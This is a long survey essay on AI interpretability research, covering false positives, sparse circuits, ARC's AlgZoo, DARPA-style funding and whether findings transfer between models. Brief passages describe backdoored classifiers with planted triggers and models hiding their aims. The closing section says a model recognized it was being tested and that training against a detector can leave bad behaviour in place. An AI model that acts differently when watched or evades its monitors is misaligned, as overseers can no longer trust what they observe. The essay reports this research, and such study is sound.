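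In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues had already warned neuroscientists that brain scans can produce false positives. They put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. They divided the scan into 8,064 small blocks and tested whether each one responded to the photographs, using a threshold that a block would pass by chance one time in 1,000. They could expect about 8 blocks to pass by chance, but 16 passed, some of them in the salmon's brain. Once the researchers corrected for the number of tests, none passed.

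*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem. It reports a test in which BERT, a well-known language model, processed 300 sentences from film reviews with random weights in place of its trained ones. Some of its activations still correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple probe could predict this better than chance. The paper cites similar results for sparse autoencoders, circuit discovery, maps of which inputs matter, and methods that match a network to a proposed algorithm.

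The BERT correlations are easy to dismiss, because the correction that removed the salmon's apparent emotions would remove them too. The probe's accuracy is real, so it is harder to dismiss. But a random network scrambles its input without destroying it, so a probe can learn to find positive words in the scrambled version. The probe's accuracy is therefore not evidence that the network has learned anything about praise.

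The paper's remedy is to run the same analysis on randomized copies of the network. With 20 copies, the chance that the trained network outscores all of them by luck is 1 in 21, or just under 5%. This test requires few resources, and researchers can make it more demanding by randomizing only the layers they are studying. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends it to pragmatic researchers too, because a method that has found nothing can also score well on a practical benchmark that lacks such a comparison. The paper makes an exception for exploratory work, which aims to come up with ideas rather than test them.

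Even after comparison with random networks, several explanations can fit equally well. Suppose that either of two neurons is enough to make a network answer "yes". A researcher looking for the smallest circuit that produces this answer could report either neuron, and removing just one would not change the answer. Researchers have found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour in networks small enough to check every possible circuit. The paper suggests reporting all the explanations that fit, then looking for an experiment that distinguishes between them.

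Others want to borrow ideas from neuroscience as well as warnings. In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) complain that interpretability researchers often find a component that affects a behaviour without working out what the component does. Neuroscientists had long known which brain circuits process speech, but they understood what each part contributed much better after they proposed the steps that recognizing speech requires and looked for those steps in the brain.

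Vilas and colleagues therefore recommend working at several of Marr's levels together, so that a theory of the task guides the search for mechanisms and the mechanisms limit the possible theories. They quote a verdict that efforts to explain the mind by mapping the brain in the finest detail have "overpromised and underdelivered". The fly models are too recent to have influenced that verdict, but Lappalainen's work supports the recommendation because it combined a map with a task. The recommendation is harder to follow for a language model, because "predict the next word" covers almost everything the model can do and explains little about how it does it.

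### From 26 attention heads to 12 nodes

Researchers have also tried to completely reverse engineer parts of language models. In the best-known early attempt, in 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary". Much of the computation happens in attention heads, components that copy information from earlier words to later ones. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice. Others use this to direct a third group's attention away from "John", and the third group copies the remaining name, "Mary", to the end.

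The circuit used 26 of the model's 144 heads and, on its own, reproduced about 87% of the model's preference for the right name. When the researchers disabled the main heads that copy names, backup heads took over. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* notes that each head contains 64 channels and the researchers did not try to explain the model's other main type of layer.

A later experiment shows why a list of components isn't enough. *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (Faumi, 2026) removed the 30% of GPT-2's neurons with the smallest weights. All 26 heads were still there, but the ones that copy names now pushed the model towards the wrong name, and its accuracy fell to 17.7%. By a standard measure of how well the model predicts ordinary text, this appeared to do less damage than removing heads at random. As with the worm's synapses, the sign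 of the effect mattered, and a diagram of the connections would not have shown it.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make networks easier to reverse engineer by setting all but the largest weights to zero after each training step (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). In the most extreme models, only about 1 in 1,000 weights remained by the end of training. They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it while every other part of the model was held at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Deleting a circuit and leaving everything else in place badly damaged performance on its task.

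One circuit closes quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. It has 12 nodes (neurons and channels) and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It adds up a signal from each opening bracket and divides by the number of tokens so far. Two brackets in 20 tokens give 0.1, and one bracket in 20 tokens gives 0.05. But two brackets in 100 tokens give only 0.02, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a simple one. The researchers tested this, and both the full model and ordinary models of similar ability made the mistake. This is some of the best evidence for Leo Gao's side of the dispute, because the explanation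 predicted a failure that nobody had been looking for, and the prediction held for models the researchers had not analyzed.

Sparse models, however, need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. The researchers chose three circuits to interpret by hand because the circuits looked simple, and each took about a day. They have also trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with a translation between the two at each layer. Changing the sparse model's record of the quotation mark changed the ordinary model's answer, but the results are preliminary.

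### Do the small circuits match the whole model?

A search for the smallest circuit that can do a task may find one that works differently from the full model. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, reproduced OpenAI's main results but found evidence of this. Gao and colleagues had warned that holding the rest of the model at its average values is an imperfect test, and that only a stricter one would give full confidence.

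*Sparse Transformer* (2026) measured part of the problem in a different sparse model, using 16 prompts from simple children's stories. For 14 of the prompts, a circuit of 20 neurons gave the right word at least 95% of the probability that the full model gave it. But removing the circuit cut the model's probability for that word at least fivefold for only 11 prompts. For some of the others, the model evidently had a second way to reach the same word. A circuit can therefore correctly explain one way the model does something without explaining every way.

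Networks may also need to be sparse during training. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) removed most of the weights from image classifiers after training. The remaining weights fell into more separate groups, but the circuits for recognizing each type of object became slightly larger.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether single weights make sense across all kinds of text, rather than on one task. For each weight, a language model wrote a short rule describing when the weight matters. The researchers then switched the weight off everywhere except where the rule applied. A good rule had to preserve at least 75% of the weight's effect, apply to no more than half of the text, and keep working on text the language model had not seen. On their strictest test, 15% of the non-zero weights in OpenAI's sparse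 model and 9.6% in another sparse model passed, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. Sparse training helps, but most of the weights that remain still have no short description that works.

### AlgZoo

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, thinks researchers should fully understand much smaller models first. ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, contains networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters (weights), compared with 124 million in GPT-2 small. The networks do simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list.

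ARC defines an explanation unusually precisely. To explain why a network is accurate, a researcher must calculate its accuracy from its weights, without running it on examples. The result should be at least as close to the true accuracy as an estimate from testing the network on random examples with the same amount of computing power. For full understanding, the researcher must also count the surprising facts about the weights that the explanation relies on, measured in bits (a yes-or-no fact that could equally have gone either way is one bit). The total should be no larger than the amount of selection that training applied to the weights.

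The smallest network that ARC describes in detail has 10 parameters and picks the smaller of two numbers. The researchers checked 14 facts about the signs and sizes of its weights and 4 comparisons between them, worth one bit each, and two near-equalities, worth 11 bits each. The total is 40 bits, which they think is about as much as training had to select. From this they calculated that the network makes a mistake about once in 13,000 lists, which was very close to its measured error rate. Testing it on random lists would have taken tens of thousands of examples.

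They more or less understand a network with 32 parameters, which finds the second-largest of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy. The next one they studied closely has 432 parameters and does the same for lists of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. One of its 16 neurons keeps track of the largest number so far, and others track what the largest would be if one recent number were left out. They used this idea to design a larger network by hand that is 99% accurate. But most of the 11 neurons they had not yet described have more complicated connections, and the small errors in their description add up. They could not calculate the 95.3% accuracy. Checking every case, which worked for the smallest network, is no longer possible because the number of cases grows exponentially with the length of the list.

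Volunteers have since explained more of this network. One found that it makes no mistakes if every number except the largest two is set to zero, which made the rest of its behaviour easier to study. But their early accounts relied largely on watching the network run, which does not meet ARC's standard.

By ordinary standards, the researchers already know a good deal about how the 432-parameter network works. The stricter standard is meant for finding rare failures. If a model does something disastrous on one in a billion inputs, a million tests will almost certainly miss it, and a description that is right about most of the model may miss it too, but a calculation from the weights could in principle find it.

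ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) reports progress on a simpler version of the problem. For networks with random weights and four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the researchers could calculate the average output more accurately than by running the network on random inputs. In some cases they needed less than a hundredth of the computing power. They could sometimes also estimate, to within 30%, the probability of events 100 times rarer than a similar amount of testing could reliably detect.

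The calculation is possible because these networks are untrained. Their activations stay close to a bell curve, and the method tracks small departures from it. Training creates departures that matter much more, and ARC does not yet know how to identify the ones to track. It has started a public contest to improve the method, with at least $100,000 in prizes. AIcrowd, which runs the contest with ARC, notes that the current method breaks down in deeper networks even when their weights are random, and describes making the calculation for trained networks as "remarkably hard".

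## DARPA programmes and focused research organizations

ARC is offering prizes for progress on one precisely defined problem. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) also starts from defined problems, but it pays teams while they work. The US government set up the agency in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. DARPA hires scientists and engineers as programme managers, usually for three to five years. A manager picks a technical goal, funds several teams to try different approaches, and sets milestones. If a team falls behind, the manager can stop paying it and spend the money elsewhere.

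In 1971, DARPA began a five-year programme to build a computer system that could understand speech with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and misunderstand fewer than 10% of sentences. In the final tests in 1976, Carnegie Mellon University's Harpy misunderstood about 5%, while two rival systems misunderstood more than half. But Harpy relied on a restricted grammar that allowed only a few dozen words at each point in a sentence, and DARPA did not pay for a follow-up. When the agency returned to speech in the mid-1980s, it had a government standards laboratory test every team's system on the same recordings and count the wrong words. Error rates then fell for years, mostly through statistical methods that used little linguistic theory.

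### Evidence from ARPA-E

Pierre Azoulay, Erica Fuchs, Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney (2019) argue in *Funding Breakthrough Research* that the ARPA model suits only some problems. The work needs a mission that people can state, and the technology has to be young enough for a modest effort to improve it greatly. Something must also be keeping good ideas from the people who could develop them, since otherwise companies would probably do the work themselves. Interpretability has a mission, and the technology is young. The last condition holds only in part. AI companies pay for a good deal of interpretability research, but university researchers can't access the internals of the most capable models.

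The best data on the DARPA model come from ARPA-E, which has used it to fund energy technology since 2009. Most public funders award a grant and then leave the researchers largely alone. *Know when to fold ‘em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) describes how ARPA-E's staff can instead abandon a project, or change its budget or timeline, as results come in. Physics Today's *ARPA–E can't reach the promised land alone* notes that ARPA-E's projects are expected to fail more often than those of the Energy Department's other applied programmes.

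Stopping projects early helps only if the milestone used to judge them is a good predictor of success, and drug companies have the same problem finding tests that predict well. Suppose an agency funds 20 projects at $1 million a year each for three years, and two of them would succeed. If all 20 run to the end, each success costs $30 million. If the manager uses a milestone after the first year to stop half of the projects that would fail, the cost per success falls to $21 million. But if the manager also stops 30% of the projects that would have succeeded, it rises to about $29 million.

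ARPA-E's programme directors also choose projects differently from a review panel. A panel that ranks proposals by average score would treat one scored 3, 3 and 3 the same as one scored 5, 3 and 1. In a separate study of the agency's internal data, Goldstein and Kearney found that programme directors tended to prefer proposals that divided reviewers, like the second, and ones that reviewers called creative. These choices did not significantly reduce the projects' short-term performance. That is encouraging, but the argument for risky projects depends on their long-term results.

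Goldstein and other colleagues also compared start-ups that ARPA-E funded in 2010 with similar clean-energy companies. The ARPA-E companies patented at about twice the rate, but had no clear advantage in surviving, raising money or finding a buyer. In a 2017 assessment, the National Academies credited the agency's empowered directors and active management, but warned that these features do not guarantee success.

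### DARPA's Explainable AI programme

DARPA's Explainable AI programme, or XAI, ran from May 2017 to 2021. It was meant to help people who use AI systems, such as an intelligence analyst who receives a recommendation or an operator in charge of an autonomous vehicle. DARPA wanted them to understand the system's decisions and trust it only when it deserved trust. Eleven teams developed methods, another studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory handled the evaluation.

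Some teams built models that were easier to understand from the start, and others trained neural networks to produce explanations along with their answers. A third group treated the model as a black box, varied its inputs, and fitted a simpler model to its outputs. About 12,700 people took part in the teams' user studies, most of them online and without supervision.

Matt Turek, who managed the programme from 2019, summarized the findings in a 2021 talk, *Explainable AI (XAI)*. People preferred systems that explained their decisions, but explanations improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough for them to need help. Interpreting an explanation took effort, which could make people do worse. Explanations helped more when the AI was wrong. Users trusted a system much more when they could give it advice than when it only explained its decisions.

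The teams found that explanations could sometimes improve accuracy, although DARPA had assumed that the most accurate models would be the hardest to explain. A method from the University of California, Berkeley, checked whether an image classifier was relying on the same kind of evidence as it had in training, and used the result to correct the classifier's first guess. This raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.0% on birds and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. At Carnegie Mellon, people with an interactive tool were better than the automated systems of 2020 at identifying classifiers that someone had secretly trained to fail when a trigger appeared. This was an early version of the exercises in which interpretability researchers look for a planted problem.

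The programme also had disappointments. The psychologists were supposed to produce a computational model of explanation but produced only a descriptive one. A team at Oregon State University compared four combinations of explanations for an AI system and found that none was clearly best. The programme's managers concluded that no single method suits everyone, since a developer and a commander need different explanations. They also concluded that the best teams combined computer science with psychology.

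DARPA had planned to test the teams on one of two common problems, but decided it would learn more from many methods on many problems. The evaluators scored how well each team had designed its user study. This was reasonable for a new field, but it gave up the direct comparison that had worked so well for speech. A programme that aims to find the best method needs a common test, even if the first version is poor.

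### Why XAI had little influence on interpretability

XAI researchers mostly asked different questions from today's interpretability researchers. A saliency map, one of the most popular XAI methods, shows which parts of an input most affect a model's output. For the toy network that scored film reviews, a small change to the input for "not" in "not good" moves the score twice as much as the same change to the input for "good", so the map would rate "not" as twice as important. That rating is correct, but a network that computed *s* = 2 − *g* − 2*n* would produce the same score and the same map for this review. That network would give +2 to a review containing neither word, while the original would give it 0. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) makes the general point that a saliency map can show what a model is sensitive to without explaining the mechanism.

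Some saliency maps did not depend much on what the model had learned. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random values, one layer at a time. Several well-known methods still produced similar maps, apparently because they were picking out edges in the image.

Language models then changed what people wanted to explain. XAI ended more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. An image classifier gives one answer, so one saliency map may be enough to explain it, but a language model can write thousands of words, each of which depends on the ones before. It can also produce a convincing but false explanation of its own behaviour. Saliency maps are little help in finding out whether a model is hiding its aims.

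The older methods are still useful, though. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as an extension of the same research agenda. Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, adds up an input's effect as the input changes from a neutral value to its actual one. Researchers now apply the same idea to a language model's internal components, which lets them choose which ones to test by experiment using little compute.

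Some DARPA money also reached the newer field. David Bau, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), worked on XAI methods that matched individual units in image networks to concepts. His group found units in an image generator that it could switch off to remove trees from the pictures. Bau, Kevin Meng and colleagues later acknowledged an XAI grant in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), which introduced one of the best-known methods for editing a fact in a language model. When they made GPT-2 XL treat Pierre Curie as a specialist in medicine, it began to describe him as a physician. Several rival methods also made the model describe the physicist Robert Millikan as a doctor or biologist, but theirs did not. Peter Hase's results later cast doubt on the paper's account of where the facts were stored.

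XAI's emphasis on user studies has spread less widely. *Study finds explainable AI often isn't tested on humans* reports that fewer than 1% of the explainable-AI papers screened by researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory had tested their explanations on people. User studies matter for interpretability too, because an auditor deciding whether a model is safe may read too much into a plausible description of a feature, and only a study of auditors would show how often that happens.

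### Focused research organizations

DARPA mostly pays teams in existing universities and companies. Adam Marblestone and colleagues argued in *Nature* in 2022 that some useful projects suit neither universities nor companies. A professor can't easily keep 20 engineers working on one tool for five years, because students and postdocs need their own publications. A company has little reason to build something that everyone can use for free. They proposed focused research organizations, non-profit start-ups that would have full-time staff, tens of millions of dollars and about five years to build one tool, dataset or method.

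*Fund Organizations Not Projects* (Institute for Progress, 2022) makes a broader case for independent research organizations. It argues that they are more efficient because the people who design the research also control the money, and cites a former DARPA director who thought this was a large part of why the ARPA model works. The paper expresses little doubt that this kind of management is more efficient, but clean comparisons are rare, and even the race between Celera and the public genome project was not a clean comparison.

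E11 Bio, which started in California in 2021, was one of the first focused research organizations. It aims to cut the cost of mapping the wiring of a mouse's brain about a hundredfold. Much of that cost comes from people correcting the mistakes software makes when it loses track of a nerve fibre or joins two together. For a fly's brain, this work took 33 person-years.

E11 gives neurons protein barcodes. Researchers use viruses to deliver a random selection of proteins to each neuron, and the proteins spread through the whole cell. They then make the tissue swell so that an ordinary light microscope can resolve finer detail, and photograph it repeatedly, staining for different proteins each time. Ten proteins, each present or absent, give 1,024 possible barcodes. If software loses track of a fibre and finds another piece with the same barcode further on, the two pieces probably belong to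 the same neuron.

In 2025 E11 reported a test on about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's hippocampus. Barcodes made automatic tracing of the labelled neurons eight times as accurate, and the software could reconnect fibres across gaps of hundreds of micrometres. This is a substantial result for about four years' work, but it does not yet show that the cost target is within reach, because a whole mouse brain is tens of thousands of times larger than the sample.

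When its first funding ends, a focused research organization can become a company, hand its work to another institution, raise money for a new goal, or close. A dataset may then need little maintenance, but software needs continued upkeep. The Lean Focused Research Organization, which has developed the Lean proof checker since 2023, therefore planned from the start to make the project self-sustaining within five years. The earliest organizations are now reaching the end of their first terms, so it is too soon to know how many of their tools will last. Even so, in December 2025 the National Science Foundation announced Tech Labs, a programme to fund independent research teams outside the usual university grants.

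### AI Forge

The US government is trying again to organize research on explaining AI. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, called for a DARPA-led programme on interpretability, control of AI systems, and robustness to attack. The reason given, Breaking Defense reported, was that experts often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes it hard to use AI where lives are at stake.

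DARPA and the National Science Foundation responded with AI Forge. In January 2026 they brought together eight leading AI companies and officials from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies to agree on research problems. The resulting agenda, DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), sets out 15 challenges, five of them under interpretability. One is to find the internal mechanisms that cause a decision and predict how they will behave under stress. Another is to automate explanations and keep checking them, because automation alone could produce "fluent but unfaithful narratives". A third is to trace why an agent planned and carried out a long series of actions. The other two are to find the causes of failures without access to a model's internals and to evaluate AI systems that do science, though both stretch the term "interpretability".

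AI Forge differs from a classic DARPA programme in several ways. A governing council chooses the projects, and the non-profit Riverside Research administers them. Each project lasts 12 months. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* mentioned budgets of $750,000 to $3 million or more, but according to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, the first round had a limit of $1.5 million, not counting computing power. The lead researcher needs to spend only 20% of their time on the project. In August 2026, 129 institutions were taking part, but no project had begun.

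DARPA plans to revise the challenges every six months, which suits a field where models change quickly. The short projects are harder to defend, since Bell's physicists needed about two years to make a transistor. A professor working one day a week for a year has time to test an idea, but probably not to build a tool that others can rely on. DARPA says it will judge the programme partly by whether it creates shared tools, standards and benchmarks, which usually require full-time engineers.

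### Other efforts and proposals

Some shared infrastructure already exists. In 2024 the National Science Foundation gave $9 million to the National Deep Inference Fabric, which Bau leads at Northeastern University. The project lets researchers run experiments on the internals of large open models without owning the computers needed to run them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* proposed more federal funding, research agreements between government laboratories and interpretability experts, and a preference for interpretable AI in government purchasing.

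Britain's equivalent of DARPA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme that set out to produce mathematical guarantees about what an AI system will do in a well-defined setting, such as running an electricity grid. If this works, people could rely on the guarantee without understanding the neural network, so the programme is closer to an alternative to interpretability than a way of funding it.

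A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* made a more ambitious proposal, to found a laboratory that would fully understand one-layer models, then move to two layers, then four. Leo Gao imagines a similar progression, in which researchers would use what they learned from an interpretable version of GPT-1 to make an interpretable GPT-2. The steps are clear, but not how long each would take. ARC still can't fully explain a network with 432 parameters, and even a one-layer language model has far more. A funder could reasonably pay for the first step and make funding for the later ones depend on its results.

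### Which tasks suit a fixed-term team

A team with five years and one goal does best when people agree on what to build and can check whether it works. E11 could start with a plan because neuroscientists had long agreed that neurons are the cells to trace. Some interpretability tasks meet these conditions, but others are far from meeting them.

| Task | Fit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Give outsiders access to the internals of large open models | Good | Users quickly notice if it doesn't work |
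| Build a varied set of models with planted problems | Good | The builders know the right answers |
| Collect real faults whose causes researchers later worked out | Good, if companies cooperate | Anyone can check whether a method would have found them |
| Fully explain a one-layer language model | Uncertain | Researchers can measure progress but can't estimate how long it will take |
| Decide whether neurons, features or something else is the right unit | Poor | Nobody can say what halfway would look like |

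One objection is that tools build in assumptions about what to study. A team that had started a five-year catalogue of autoencoder features in 2024 would have seen many researchers return to neurons by 2026. It would then have had to abandon its plan or keep promoting a unit of analysis that others had begun to doubt. The safest tools may be those that assume the least, such as one that gives access to raw activations and lets researchers apply any unit they like.

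Benchmarks can also mislead a field. Harpy passed its test partly because the grammar was restricted, and a method could find every planted problem just by detecting traces of how researchers planted them. An organization that builds a test set would have to keep adding new kinds of problems, which is difficult if it closes after five years.

Gao's defence of ambitious interpretability suggests the table is too pessimistic about the unit of analysis. He thinks researchers can measure progress without a precise definition of full understanding, much as AI developers have made rapid progress without agreeing on a definition of AGI. A DARPA-style manager could fund one team that works with neurons, another that works with autoencoder features and a third that trains sparse models. All three would have to predict how the same models behave after researchers change something inside them. This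 is a strong argument for funding competing teams, but not for giving one organization a single plan. The manager would need tests of intermediate difficulty, because if every team scored zero, the manager couldn't use the scores to decide which team to stop funding.

Even this competition might not produce a winner. A mathematician who commented on Gao's post asked whether each explanation might hold only for some kinds of text, so that separate explanations could together cover all the relevant data without any single one explaining the whole model. Neurons might then be the best unit for one behaviour and features for another. An average score could hide this pattern, so the manager would have to report each team's results separately for different kinds of text and behaviour.

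## How neural networks differ from the objects of natural science

A funder who models an interpretability programme on DARPA or the Human Genome Project assumes that neural networks resemble rockets or DNA in the ways that made those projects work. In the 1960s, the philosopher Mary Hesse developed a method for checking this kind of assumption. Her method makes some of the historical cases look more relevant to neural networks and others less.

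### Hesse's three kinds of property

Physicists have long pictured the molecules of a gas as billiard balls. Hesse sorted the properties in such a comparison into three groups, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* explains. The positive analogy contains the properties that the two things share, the negative analogy contains those on which they differ, and the neutral analogy contains those that nobody has tested yet. The untested properties are useful because they suggest experiments.

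| | Billiard balls and gas molecules | Steam engines and neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| **Shared** | Both have mass | Engineers built both largely by trial and error, before anyone had a general theory |
| **Unshared** | Only the balls have colours | Gas molecules are interchangeable, but weights are not |
| **Untested** | Do both have the same cross section when they collide? | Can a few overall quantities predict the behaviour that matters for safety? |

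A scientific model can be right about the properties that have been tested and wrong about others. Niels Bohr's model of the atom matched hydrogen well, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that its untested properties turned out to be wrong for atoms with more than one electron.

Counting similarities doesn't help much in judging an analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives a deliberately absurd example. "Same colour" among swans follows the same logical rules as "same length" among lines. Swans of one colour often gather in groups, but nobody should expect lines of one length to do so. To exclude such analogies, Mary Hesse required a causal link between the shared properties and the conclusion. She also rejected any analogy in which the two things differed in something essential. By that rule, physicists had to stop comparing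 heat to a fluid once they learned that the total amount of heat can change. The rule is too strict, because Carnot's limit on the efficiency of engines, which he derived by treating heat as a fluid, still holds. Whether a difference is essential depends on the conclusion we want to draw.

For each historical case, one has to work out why it succeeded or failed and check whether the same reason applies to neural networks. A good match makes a conclusion from the case worth taking seriously, but doesn't show how probable it is.

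### What researchers can do to a network

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, listed the advantages of studying artificial networks in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). Researchers can record every neuron's response to millions of inputs, without noise, and return to the same neurons the next day. They also have the sign and strength of every connection. The worm's connectome lacked that information, so it is a weaker warning for interpretability.

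Researchers can also copy a model exactly. Olah and his collaborators all knew one unit in an image classifier as a car detector. When a colleague elsewhere posted a picture made from that classifier, Olah could tell by eye which neurons had been used to make it. Neuroscientists can't share a brain, and the simulations of the crustacean's stomach circuit showed how misleading an average over several animals can be. With exact copies, every team can take the same test on the same model, which makes DARPA's speech programme a better precedent. But only the developers of the most capable models have copies of them.

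Anyone with the weights can change one part of a network, run it again and compare the results within minutes. The engineers who set off bombs inside Saturn V engines got feedback nearly that fast, while cancer researchers waited years for a trial. The long delays in medicine are therefore a poor guide to how long an interpretability experiment takes, though they may still be some guide to how long it takes to come up with a good idea.

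Finally, researchers can redesign the object they study, as OpenAI did with its sparse models. Bell's physicists had a similar advantage when metallurgists made purer crystals for them. But Bell also used those crystals in its transistors, so what the physicists learned applied to the product. Sparse models cost too much to replace ordinary ones, so researchers still have to show that what they learn from a sparse model is true of the model people use.

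### Why access has not been enough

Christopher Potts argues in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that neural networks should be much easier to understand than living things, because they are "closed, deterministic systems that we designed and built ourselves". That is roughly true of a single pass through a network, although an agent that searches the web is hardly closed. But because training sets the weights, researchers have no blueprint that shows what each one is for.

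Better recordings may not bring a theory any closer. Neuroscientists have greatly improved their recordings over the past decade, but Ba writes in *Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that a theory linking computation to intelligent behaviour remains elusive. Ba thinks it may have become more elusive as researchers moved away from tightly controlled experiments. The microprocessor study reached a similar result with perfect recordings of a chip. Even with complete data on what every part is doing, researchers still have to decide which few facts to keep. For a gas, temperature and pressure turned out to be enough. Interpretability researchers are still arguing over whether to keep track of neurons, features or something else.

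Perhaps only part of a network has a simple description. It seems to the Google DeepMind team that networks contain some legible structure, which drives the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. The team thinks interpretability researchers have succeeded with the legible part and made little progress on the rest. If so, the early successes are a poor guide to how long it will take to understand whole networks.

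Size is another difference. Olah estimated that early vision uses about 150 million neurons in one region of the human brain but only about 1,000 in the image classifier he studied, partly because the classifier reuses the same weights at every position in a picture. People could look at all 1,000, but a large language model can have more than a million neurons, too many for anyone to look at without software.

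The transistor case gains the most from this. Physicists had a theory of semiconductors for 16 years before they saw which part of it mattered, and more measurements of the same kind might not have shown them.

### Which findings carry over to the next model

The most damaging difference is that developers replace their models every few months. Olah and his colleagues wrote in 2020 that if different networks learn the same things, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features. If networks mostly learn different things, researchers would have to pick a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year". Trott quotes this passage in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) and argues that the field still has no theory of which findings should generalize.

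Trott points out that components in two models can match in what they do, when they form during training, where they are, how they connect to other components, or the geometry of their weights. Trott tested timing and location in Pythia, a family of small open language models, using four sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each size had nine versions that started from different random weights. Trott looked for attention heads that focus on the previous word, which is the first step in how an induction head works. In nearly every case they appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, and slightly earlier in the larger models. Their location varied more, and in the smallest models the strongest one was sometimes in layer 3 and sometimes in layer 4. A researcher who had studied one model could therefore predict when these heads would form in another, but not exactly where. Trott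 measured only where the heads direct their attention, not how much they contribute to the model's predictions.

Other results are similarly mixed. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), a review, concludes that some circuits are universal but many are specific to one model or task. *What, Where, and How* (2026) objects to treating universality as a single yes-or-no question. In models of computer code, it found that how much different languages share varied from model to model, but the ranking of those amounts did not.

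Even a single task may involve more than one circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared 136 pairs of task variants, each pair drawn from a single task. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also explained the model's behaviour on the other variant. In 86 pairs only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 pairs neither did.

Steering vectors transfer best between closely related models. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), vectors that improved a Qwen model's mathematics usually still helped when researchers moved them among the base, chat and mathematics versions of the same model. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), a Qwen model with a preference for cats generated lists of numbers, and researchers trained other models on the lists. In a copy of the original model, the preference rose from 2% of answers to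 68%. Models of four other sizes from the same family barely changed, apparently because the direction that carried the preference in the first model did not represent it in the others.

Researchers can sometimes translate between models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) trained one dictionary of features on a Llama and a Qwen model together. To move a steering vector from Llama to Qwen, the researchers found the shared features that best matched it in Llama and used their directions in Qwen. This worked for a vector that makes a model flatter its users. Translation requires access to both models, so nobody can prepare it before the new model exists.

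Probes have a related problem when developers train a model further. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning a model on only 256 examples that taught it to refuse harmful requests lowered the scores of ordinary probes by 8.1 points. Storing the weights less precisely had no comparable effect. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found that new probes recovered most of such losses, so the information was still there but its direction had shifted. In *Represented but misread* (2026), post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant, only slightly weakened probes for a text's authorship that read activations at the words of the text itself. Probes at the last position, where the model is about to answer, often did worse after post-training. Later training may largely preserve the information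 a model encodes about a text but change how the model uses it, which would fit both results.

The knowledge that carries over in these studies is mostly general, such as the fact that a type of component exists or that some information is present. Researchers often have to find the particular location or direction again. Nanda and his colleagues say that much of the field's work doesn't transfer well and that it is hard to predict what will. They suggest prioritizing topics that have stayed relevant for years across different designs, such as superposition.

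This causes problems for both applied and basic research. A probe is easy to replace, but its user has to notice that it has stopped working. A complete account of one model would consist largely of details specific to that model, which carry over worst to other models. Leo Gao responds in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that researchers who fully understood small models might find recurring motifs, and could use them to study the next model faster.

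The genome project and drug discovery are much weaker precedents here, because people's DNA and bodies stay nearly the same while neural networks keep changing. Influenza is a closer match. The virus changes so fast that experts choose new strains for the vaccine every year, but their knowledge of how it infects cells and how to make a vaccine remains valid. Pasteur's work on rabies is also a relevant precedent, because his culture methods failed but the idea of weakening the infectious agent still worked.

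### Models that respond to study

Unlike a gas, a model may behave better because it is being tested. Reading its activations doesn't disturb it, but it can recognize a test from the text it receives, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Training a model to lower a detector's score creates another problem, because it rewards any change that lowers the score, including one that leaves the bad behaviour in place.

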